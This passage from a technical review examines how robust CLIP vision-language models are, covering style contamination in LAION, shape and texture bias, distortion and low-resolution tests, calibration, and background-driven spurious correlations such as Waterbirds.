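The team set each classifier's threshold to reach 98% precision on a validation set, meaning that 98% of the images it accepted belonged to the intended class. They chose such a strict threshold because drawings among the photographs would have ruined the experiment, while losing good photographs only made the dataset smaller. At this threshold, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. The team used them to extract two datasets from LAION-200M, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million, which left out almost two thirds of the collection.

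The classifiers also made it possible to check the 2023 experiment. At least 6.4% of the set pruned for all six tests (more than 11 million images) were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000). The experiment had equalised the distance to the nearest training image but left a huge difference in exposure to the style.

The test sets also contained images in the wrong style. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images, about 10% of DomainNet's paintings were actually photographs, and 11% of its photographs were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their classifiers to make clean versions of the tests, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 15,800.

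### What CLIP loses without renditions

They then trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. For two more models, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the photographs with renditions. All four were ViT-B/32 models trained on 57 million image-text pairs. The table gives their average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The two columns cover different categories, so accuracies are only comparable within a column.

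| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural (photographs only) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on photographs scored 21.8 points lower on renditions than the model trained on a random sample, a drop of more than half. It scored slightly higher on photographs. The drop looks smaller on the original, uncleaned tests because stray photographs among the renditions raise the photographs-only model's score to 22.0%.

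LAION-Natural also lacks ambiguous images, which make up between a quarter and two thirds of the random sample, depending on how strict the classifiers are. Their absence could have caused the loss, but clear renditions are enough to restore the accuracy, since models trained on the two mixtures, which also contain no ambiguous images, match or beat the model trained on the random sample. That model reached its accuracy with fewer clear renditions, an estimated 8% to 14% of its training images compared with 23% and 28% in the mixtures, so ambiguous images probably help as well, though the team did not test this.

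Adding more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 to 45 million images and divided the accuracy of each photographs-only model by that of its random counterpart. The ratio stayed near 0.4 on most rendition tests at every size and was around 1 or higher on photographs. They expect the same at larger scales. This is plausible because the ratio was so steady, but OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many image-text pairs as their largest model.

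They also looked for the mixture with the best overall accuracy, giving photographs and renditions equal weight, but they reported the result inconsistently. In the main text they recommend between one and three photographs per rendition, while in a figure caption they recommend between one and three renditions per photograph. An even split falls within both ranges. Having only 16 million renditions available also limited the experiment.

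Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions reduced accuracy on photographs by only 1.1 points and raised it on renditions by 24.3. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two broad web sources diluted the strengths of each. Deliberately adding a missing style seems to offer a much better trade-off than adding another general collection.

### How much transfer remains

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a fair description of the high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which depend heavily on renditions in the training data. But CLIP can still transfer something from photographs to drawings. The photographs-only model was right 17.8% of the time on the tests, which have between 200 and about 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right at most 0.5% of the time. Its accuracy on renditions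 was 45% of the random-sample model's. The team also says that CLIP does generalise slightly, though much less than researchers had assumed.

Training on photographs also helps models learn about renditions more efficiently, though it isn't enough by itself. When the team added renditions step by step to fixed sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

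The 17.8% figure may overstate how well CLIP transfers to styles it was not trained on. An error rate of 2% would leave about a million images in LAION-Natural that are not clearly photographs. Even when applied correctly, the labelling rule admits some non-photographic material, such as high-quality computer graphics and objects with logos. A modest number of renditions in the training data helps a lot, so these images could account for part of the score.

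The opposite bias is also possible, because LAION's photographs and renditions probably show different objects and the team did not control for this. Some categories might therefore be too rare in LAION-Natural for the model to learn them. This is unlikely to explain much of the loss, because the model trained on LAION-Natural did well on photographs of largely the same categories.

The experiment concerns only style. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION-200M, so removing renditions did not weaken CLIP's advantage on these datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect that contamination also inflates scores for other kinds of domain shift. Showing this would require a separate classifier for each kind, and some kinds, such as unusual viewpoints, are harder to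 define than drawings.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that CLIP, after further training on ImageNet, does worse on datasets that are less similar to ImageNet, and interprets this as consistent with domain contamination. But the CLIP model had already seen many styles before this further training, so the experiment doesn't test what a model can do without having seen them.

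### New styles and new combinations

Training on photographs alone is an extreme case. A web collection is more likely to include many styles, with some objects common in one style and absent from another. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mixed training data in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

In domain generalisation, a model is tested on a style that is absent from its training data. For example, it might have to classify a sketch of a lion after training on photographs, paintings and clip art of dogs and lions, but no sketches of anything. In compositional generalisation, the training data includes sketches of dogs but not of lions, so the model has to combine what it learned about lions from photographs with what it learned about sketches from dogs. The dog sketches should make the task easier.

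Kempf and colleagues combined ImageNet-Captions, a set of captioned ImageNet photographs built by Fang and colleagues, with pictures from DomainNet. DomainNet has no captions, so they generated simple ones such as "a sketch of a dog". They tested the models on 15 of DomainNet's 345 categories, including lion, penguin, banana and tractor. The training data always included photographs of these 15 categories. The researchers varied which other styles it included, and whether it included the remaining 330 categories in the test style.

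Every model then classified the same images of the 15 held-out categories in the test style, choosing among all 345 labels. The results are averages over three training runs with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training images | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 0.8% |
| Photographs, 330 categories in the test style | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
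| Photographs, all other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 4.8% |
| Photographs, all other styles, 330 categories in the test style | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus the 15 held-out categories in the test style | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 51.5% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points and on clip art by 7.1, even though the model had never seen the test style. So CLIP can apply what it learns to a new style if it has seen enough related ones. For sketches, clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or slightly reduced accuracy. Accuracy on paintings did not improve, perhaps because paintings are often almost as detailed as photographs, which the model could already learn from.

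Every such model still scored lower than one that had seen the held-out categories in the test style, by at least 14 points for sketches. Kempf and colleagues added the missing pictures in steps to see whether a few would be enough. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added, and the models reached the top score only with all of them.

Training with language made a modest difference at best. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures and judged CLIP slightly more robust, though the classifiers also benefited from more styles. Neither was consistently more accurate. When the test style was completely new, the classifiers scored higher on four of the five styles, all except sketches. When the training data included part of the test style, CLIP scored higher on sketches, clip art and paintings.

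### Why sketches of dogs may not help with lions

Training on images of the 330 categories in the test style helped surprisingly little. When the only other training data was photographs, adding these images left accuracy on sketches unchanged and lowered it on clip art and paintings. Kempf and colleagues suspected that because every sketch in the training data belonged to one of the 330 categories, a model could learn that sketches only show those categories. It might then label a sketch of a lion as "dog", or as something else it had seen in sketches, even though "lion" was on the list.

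To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only categories that are not among the 345 labels. A model can still learn from these what sketches look like, but the shortcut no longer leads it to a wrong label on the list. Accuracy on the held-out sketches rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training data were only photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included all the other styles. The 36.9% is also higher than the 30.1% of the model trained without any sketches, so partial exposure to a style can help.

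The replacement sketches came from another collection and covered different categories, so more than the overlap with the label list changed. In another experiment that addresses this problem, Kempf and colleagues kept the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in the training data and gradually removed the DomainNet categories. Accuracy on the held-out sketches rose almost steadily as the overlap shrank. Ordinary classifiers had the same weakness, so it doesn't come from CLIP's training method. They gained 7.9 points when the team replaced the overlapping sketches.

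This is a problem in practice because a model's developers can't know which labels its users will choose. If the training data include sketches of most items on a user's list, the model may be worse at recognising sketches of the few remaining items than if it had been trained on no sketches at all.

The effect may be weaker in large, varied datasets. Kempf and colleagues repeated the tests on sketches and clip art, replacing ImageNet-Captions with about 10 million image-text pairs from CC12M, a web collection. When all the other styles were present, partial exposure to the test style now raised accuracy by 2.6 points on clip art and 0.5 on sketches. They attribute this to the many sketches and clip-art images already in CC12M. Without the other styles, partial exposure still reduced accuracy, by 6.6 points on sketches. All their datasets are much smaller than LAION-400M.

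Compositional generalisation may also explain why the two LAION experiments had different results. The 2023 pruning removed sketches that closely matched the tests but left millions of other renditions, and accuracy barely fell. The 2024 experiment removed renditions as a class, and accuracy more than halved. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the pruned models could combine what they had learned about an object from photographs with what they had learned about sketches from other objects, but they say they haven't ruled out other explanations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) examines this using combinations of concepts that occur in real benchmarks but never in the training data.

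### Shared features and circuits

A model trained on all the other styles and on 330 categories of quick drawings, which are rough line doodles, classified 50.7% of quick drawings correctly when their category was among the 330, but only 1.7% when it was not. It had learned to recognise doodles of particular things, but not to use what it had learned from photographs and paintings to recognise doodles of other things.

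Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions caused the low accuracy. About half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", and the rest used a neutral word such as "picture". The model might have grouped doodles by the word "doodle" instead of by their content, and its vectors for quick drawings did lie apart from those for other styles. Training with only neutral captions made the vectors overlap much more, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell further, to 0.7%, so similar final vectors were evidently not enough for the model to recognise those categories.

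They then looked at how the image encoder arrives at those vectors. One test compared how the encoder arranges the categories relative to each other in different styles. For instance, if its vectors for photographs of lions and dogs are close together, its vectors for sketches of them should be too. Quick drawings matched the other styles least well in the intermediate layers, even in the model whose final vectors overlapped.

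Another test compared circuits, the parts of the network that matter most for recognising a given category in a given style. Kempf and colleagues estimated how much the score for a category would change if they set a neuron's output to zero. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and, for each of these, the three neurons in earlier layers that influenced it most. These neurons form a graph, so the graph for "lion in sketches" can be compared with the one for "lion in photographs". On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for quick drawings had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, while the average for the other styles' circuits was 0.268. The circuits for quick drawings also shared fewer neurons with those for other styles.

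The team looked for shared features in the final vectors of styles to which the models generalised better. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few components, which often correspond to something a person can recognise. In models trained on CC12M, adding other styles increased the overlap between the most important features of different styles by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches.

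These measurements fit the idea that a model generalises to a new combination of object and style when it processes the object similarly across styles, but they don't establish that the similar processing causes the generalisation. The difference in circuit similarity is small, the contrast depends largely on one unusual style, and Kempf and colleagues did not alter a model's circuits to test whether its accuracy on unseen categories would change.

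## Which changes of texture, style and image quality still cause errors?

A drawing usually keeps an object's outline but simplifies its surface. CLIP's low accuracy on drawings and other renditions when its training data lack them could therefore mean it relies too much on texture. Researchers have tested this directly by giving objects the wrong texture. They have also tested CLIP on images with blur, odd poses, low resolution and artificial distortions.

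### Texture and shape

The standard texture test comes from work on conventional networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to put elephant skin on a cat. The cat's outline remained, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The same network learned to rely on shape when they trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with repainted textures.

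The full cue-conflict test has 1,200 such images, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another, out of 16 categories. An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If $A_{\text{shape}}$ and $A_{\text{texture}}$ are the shares of images on which a model names the shape category and the texture category, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{A_{\text{shape}}}{A_{\text{shape}} + A_{\text{texture}}}$$

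For example, a model whose answer matches the shape on 45% of the images, the texture on 30% and neither on 25% has a shape bias of 60%. So does a model whose answer matches the shape on 6% and the texture on 4%, because the formula leaves out answers that match neither.

Shape bias measures how often people or models classify an image by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. It averages 96% for people and is 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports about 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's 2021 models. This CLIP model relies on shape much more than the ResNet-50 does, but it still chooses the texture in about 40% of the cases where it names either one.

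In 2023, Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 51 zero-shot CLIP-type models with 127 ImageNet models in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. The CLIP-type models generally had a stronger shape bias, even when the other models were trained on labelled datasets much larger than ImageNet. Model size doesn't explain this, since the larger of two models trained on the same 80 million LAION pairs had a shape bias of 54% and the smaller 63%.

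The cue-conflict test forces a choice between two contradictory cues, so it measures which cue a model prefers, not how well the model would do without one of them. To avoid this limitation, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress shape, texture or colour separately and measure the effect on people and networks. They conclude that conventional convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture. This doesn't change the cue-conflict scores, but it makes a low shape bias weaker evidence that a network can't use shape.

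### How fine-tuning and prompts change shape bias

Further training can reduce CLIP's shape bias. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) adapted two CLIP models to ImageNet in four ways. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the image encoder as a classifier on ImageNet's labels, while contrastive fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with texts. CoOp and Tip-Adapter leave both encoders unchanged and train only a small addition.

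| Adaptation to ImageNet | Shape bias, ViT-B/32 | Shape bias, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9% | 48.7% |

Only ordinary fine-tuning reduced shape bias substantially. Contrastive fine-tuning used the same ImageNet photographs, so the photographs are probably not the main cause of the reduction. Tu and colleagues suggest that matching images with text helps a model learn shape, though they haven't tested why it would.

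Fine-tuning on larger input images also made models rely more on texture, and shape bias fell in all seven pairs of models in the 2023 study. For a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION, raising the image width from 224 to 384 pixels increased ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 45% to 33%. A developer who compared these two models only on ImageNet accuracy would choose the one that relies more on texture.

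Users can also influence the balance between shape and texture in multimodal language models by telling them what to look for. Gavrikov and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on models available in early 2024, many of which use a CLIP image encoder. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most scored above CLIP ViT-L/14, which Gavrikov and colleagues take as evidence that adding a language model shifts decisions towards shape.

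Their comparison of 11 models with the exact encoder each one uses gives less support to that view. Shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five models and lower in six, but only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The language model can evidently change which cue determines the answer, but it doesn't consistently favour shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues then tried prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image" and had another language model write new prompts based on the scores. Prompting lowered shape bias to as little as 49% and raised it to as much as 72%, with little loss of accuracy. Steering towards texture was often easier than towards shape. Even the highest shape bias was 24 points below the human average, so prompting alone can't make such a model rely on shape as much as people do.

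### Natural and synthetic shifts

CLIP did poorly on tests where image damage destroys texture, even though a preference for shape should help there. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models with ImageNet models of the same architecture on seven natural and three synthetic shifts. The table shows the accuracy of two of these model pairs, with synthetic shifts in the last two rows.

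| Test set | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 76.1% | 59.9% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 71.2% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% | 33.6% | 31.4% |
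| Youtube-BB | 50.1% | 56.7% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-Vid | 60.1% | 64.9% | 77.7% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 26.7% | 50.8% | 40.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 20.2% | 12.7% | 30.6% | 17.2% |

Wang and colleagues write that CLIP is more accurate than the ImageNet models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. Their results support this for the ResNets but not for the vision transformers (ViT). The CLIP version of ViT-B/32 is more accurate only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both consist of renditions. It still has positive effective robustness on the other shifts because its ImageNet accuracy is 15 points lower. But its advantage in accuracy is limited to styles that are common in web data and almost absent from ImageNet.

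On the synthetic shifts, CLIP is less accurate than the ImageNet-trained model in both pairs, again partly because its standard accuracy is lower. On ImageNet-C, the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet keeps 65% of its standard accuracy and the CLIP version keeps 64%. For the ResNet-50, the ImageNet model keeps 51% and the CLIP version keeps 45%. CLIP shows none of the advantage here that it has on renditions.

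The third synthetic test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a model changes its answer when a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. CLIP's predictions were about twice as unstable as those of the matching ImageNet models, with each model scored relative to a fixed baseline. Automatically optimised prompts hardly changed any of these results. CLIP was also generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which alter images deliberately to cause errors.

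CLIP has a high shape bias but still does poorly on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints textures and leaves shapes in place. CLIP's ViT-B/32 keeps only 27% of its standard accuracy on this test, compared with 39% for its ImageNet counterpart. Both can be true because shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture. CLIP may choose shape over texture more often and still fail to recognise many objects once the texture is wrong.

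### Did test images in the training data help?

Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP does better on natural shifts partly because its training data contain similar images. They considered Radford and colleagues' overlap analysis inadequate because it assumed that overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Wang and colleagues used YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of it. They removed every test image that closely resembled a YFCC100M image and tested CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized-ImageNet.

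This fits their suspicion but is weak evidence for it, since images with a close match online may be easier to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the model, and their results suggest that close matches matter little for photographic tests like ImageNetV2.

### Pose, partial views and other visual factors

An average over a test set can hide a weakness that affects only some pictures. Tu and colleagues looked for these weaknesses using ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test photographs by what is unusual about them, such as the object's pose or colour. They measured effective robustness for each factor relative to a model's accuracy on all of ImageNet-X.

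CLIP-type models did better than ImageNet models on six of the ten factors:

- unusual colour, shape or texture
- an object that is smaller or larger than usual
- an uncommon subtype of the category

They did worse on unusual poses and partial views of objects, and about the same on unusual backgrounds. Partial view is the closest of the ten factors to occlusion. The study left out lighting because it used only factors with enough labelled photographs.

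Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better on pose and background. Increasing the LAION data from 80 million to 2 billion pairs raised overall accuracy but left the models on the same trend line for each factor. More data from one source therefore improves accuracy on unusual poses only as much as it improves accuracy in general.

The 2024 study added damage that follows a scene's three-dimensional layout. Its fog thickens with distance, unlike the fog in ImageNet-C. Tu and colleagues tested LAION-trained CLIP-type models on six such effects at five strengths. As standard accuracy rose, accuracy on damaged images rose faster for models with convolutional image encoders than for those with vision transformers, especially when the damage was strong. In OpenAI's original tests, architecture had made little difference to robustness,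 but that evidently doesn't hold for every kind of shift.

### Does CLIP's confidence fall when it makes more errors?

Errors do less harm if users can tell from the model's confidence that an answer may be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Earlier work reported that CLIP was well calibrated, but Tu and colleagues found that this depended on the training data. CLIP models trained on the 80-million-pair version of LAION were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet models.

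A simple adjustment to the softmax temperature, using half of ImageNet's test photographs, improved calibration. After all models were adjusted this way, zero-shot CLIP-type models were better calibrated than the others, including on shifted sets such as ImageNet-A that were not used for the adjustment. Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate but less well calibrated. Anyone who uses CLIP's confidence to decide which images a person should check would therefore need to calibrate it first.

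### Low resolution

Models often get only a few pixels of detail in images from security cameras and satellites, or when an object is far away. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, tested 66 versions of ten families of vision-language models on 15 datasets. They shrank each picture and then enlarged it to the size the model expects, which removes detail without changing what the picture shows. The table gives the average accuracy of three CLIP-type models of ViT-B/16 size, released from 2021 to 2024.

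| Image width before enlargement | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 69.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| 128 pixels | 68.8% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| 64 pixels | 65.2% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| 32 pixels | 53.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| 16 pixels | 28.1% | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models lost little accuracy when images were shrunk to as small as 64 pixels, but at 32 pixels they lost between 16 and 22 points compared with full size. They often mistook an object for a similar one, such as a vulture for a bald eagle. Larger models were more robust. The quality of the training data mattered more than the amount. Models trained on the 1.4 billion pairs of DataComp-1B generally did better than models trained on LAION's larger set, and SigLIP was among the less robust models despite training on 10 billion pairs. Models built for larger input images were also less robust, probably because small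 images have to be enlarged more to fit them.

To rank models, researchers often use the share of full-size accuracy that a model keeps, $\gamma$. Pathak and colleagues point out that this rewards models that were guessing all along. One model classified 2.7% of aircraft pictures correctly at full size and 1% at 16 pixels, which is chance level. Its $\gamma$ was 37%, among the highest on that dataset. They correct for this with

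$$\Gamma = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-200E^2}\right)$$

where $E$ is the full-size accuracy minus chance. Here $E$ is 0.017, so the score falls from 37% to about 2%. For a model far above chance, the correction makes almost no difference.

Results on satellite images differed from the rest. The ranking of models by average robustness correlated almost perfectly with their ranking on ImageNet (0.99), but only weakly with their ranking on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use (0.26). Someone classifying low-resolution satellite images can't safely choose a model by its robustness on everyday photographs.

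Running the pictures through super-resolution programs first, to try to restore missing detail, reduced EVA-CLIP's accuracy at 16 pixels from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%. Pathak and colleagues instead kept the model's weights fixed and trained small additions to its layers, so that a shrunken picture gave nearly the same vector as the original. This raised average accuracy at 16 pixels by 2.6 to 6.8 percentage points and lowered it at full size by 0.6 to 1.5.

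### Distortions that are rare even on the web

ImageNet-C tests generalisation only if a model hasn't already learned from blurred, noisy or heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images with similar damage are easy to find in LAION, and argues that ImageNet-C therefore no longer counts as unseen for models trained on the web.

Blurred and compressed images are so common online that the training data for OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models probably included them. If so, seeing some damaged images was not enough to make the models robust to them. Wang and colleagues had suspected instead that CLIP did poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacked such images.

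Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be very rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a piece of another picture of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
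- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and similar figures.
- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. The distorted images were meant to be less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. This was checked by measuring each set's distance from LAION with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of image vectors. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The vectors came from a CLIP-trained encoder, so the distance reflects how differently a model of the kind under test represents the images. It can't rule out that LAION contains some images like these.

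The distortions leave enough information to recognise most objects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based classifier on distorted training photographs, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

### How models compared with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal language models from 2024 and 19 people. Each person classified 600 images, looking at each for 2.5 seconds and then choosing one of 16 icons within 2 seconds. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the table is not the same person for every distortion. Random guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

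The CLIP model in the table is OpenAI's ViT-L/14 after fine-tuning on labelled ImageNet photographs, so its scores don't measure zero-shot robustness. EVA-G is a large image classifier whose training included filling in hidden parts of pictures.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | CLIP, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
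| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 49.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 22.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

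EVA-G, the fine-tuned CLIP, a second EVA model (66.8%) and a larger CLIP model trained on LAION (57.3%) all beat the best people on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the average person but not the best. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because a few years earlier people were far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures.

On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, which break up texture and contours across the whole picture, the best people match or beat almost every model. At the highest strength of vertical lines, they beat all of them. The models lead on average because of the other three distortions. CLIP's lead depends entirely on the checkerboard distortion. Without it, CLIP would average 49.7% and the best people 53.6%.

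The high scores on stickers and geometric shapes may not reflect better recognition of objects. These distortions cover more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues think some models identify the category from the background that is still visible, a cue that can mislead them on other images.

They also checked whether models and people fail on the same pictures, using error consistency:

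$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. An observed agreement of 70% would then give a $\kappa$ of about 0.38. A $\kappa$ of 1 would mean identical errors. The measured values stayed below about 0.45 and were no higher than researchers had found for older models. The new models make fewer mistakes on these pictures, but a person still can't reliably predict which pictures the models will get wrong.

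## Which spurious correlations does CLIP learn, and does scale remove them?

Some models' high scores on LAION-C may come partly from recognising backgrounds instead of objects. A correlation between a category and an incidental feature, such as its usual background, is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in general.

### Why matching captions can reward a background

CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps the model pick the right caption. As an invented example, suppose a model has to choose between two equally common captions, one about a camel and one about a cow. Camels stand on sand in 90% of their pictures and on grass in the other 10%, and for cows the percentages are reversed. Sand alone then makes the camel caption nine times as likely as the cow caption. If the animal's shape points to the right caption 95% of the time, it gives odds of 19 to 1. For a camel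 on sand, the two cues together give odds of 171 to 1, or a probability of 99.4%, provided their errors are independent. A model that ignored the sand would give the camel caption a probability of only 95% and have a higher loss.

For a cow on a beach, shape favours "cow" by 19 to 1 and sand favours "camel" by 9 to 1, which leaves odds of about 2 to 1 for "cow". If the cow is far away and its shape is correct only 80% of the time, shape favours "cow" by only 4 to 1. That is less than the 9 to 1 from sand, so the model predicts "camel".

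The example suggests that scale alone won't remove the correlation between camels and sand. Ten times as many pictures with the same mix of subjects and backgrounds would leave the odds for sand at 9 to 1. A larger encoder may recognise shapes better, which would help it identify the animal correctly despite the sand, but the sand would be just as informative. Only data with a larger share of camels away from sand would change those odds.

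CLIP also has trouble separating an object from its surroundings. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie et al., 2022) compared labels with CLIP's vectors for individual parts of a picture instead of the whole. In a picture of a bird, CLIP predicted "bird" at every location, including the background.

### Waterbirds

The usual test for background reliance is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, according to *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024), so a classifier trained on the dataset can do well by recognising water. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on these pictures, so any sensitivity to the background must come from its web data.

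Ranasinghe and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model they had trained themselves, and a modified version they call CLIPpy.

| Model | Waterbirds over water | Waterbirds over land | Landbirds over land | Landbirds over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Their own CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

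When the background doesn't match the bird, OpenAI's CLIP loses 18.2 points of accuracy on waterbirds and 8.6 on landbirds, while CLIPpy loses 2.0 and 4.1. Unlike the CLIP baseline trained in the same paper, CLIPpy takes the largest value of each feature across all image locations, and both its encoders start from pretrained weights. Changes to a model's design and initial training can therefore make it less sensitive to backgrounds, even if its captions still come from the web.

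Researchers usually summarise such results as worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups by combining each category with each background, which gives four groups here, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g$$

For OpenAI's CLIP this is 70.1%. If 95% of the birds of each kind appeared against their usual background, the model's average accuracy would be about 93%, which would hardly show the weakness.

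Published results for the same model differ widely. For zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, a 2023 paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 27.3% and a 2025 paper reports 83.6%. Different label wording may explain some of this gap, because few captions contain the word "landbird". Comparing results within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

### How CounterAnimal was built

Waterbirds is artificial, and most other tests of spurious correlations target those that ImageNet models learn. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP that uses real photographs.

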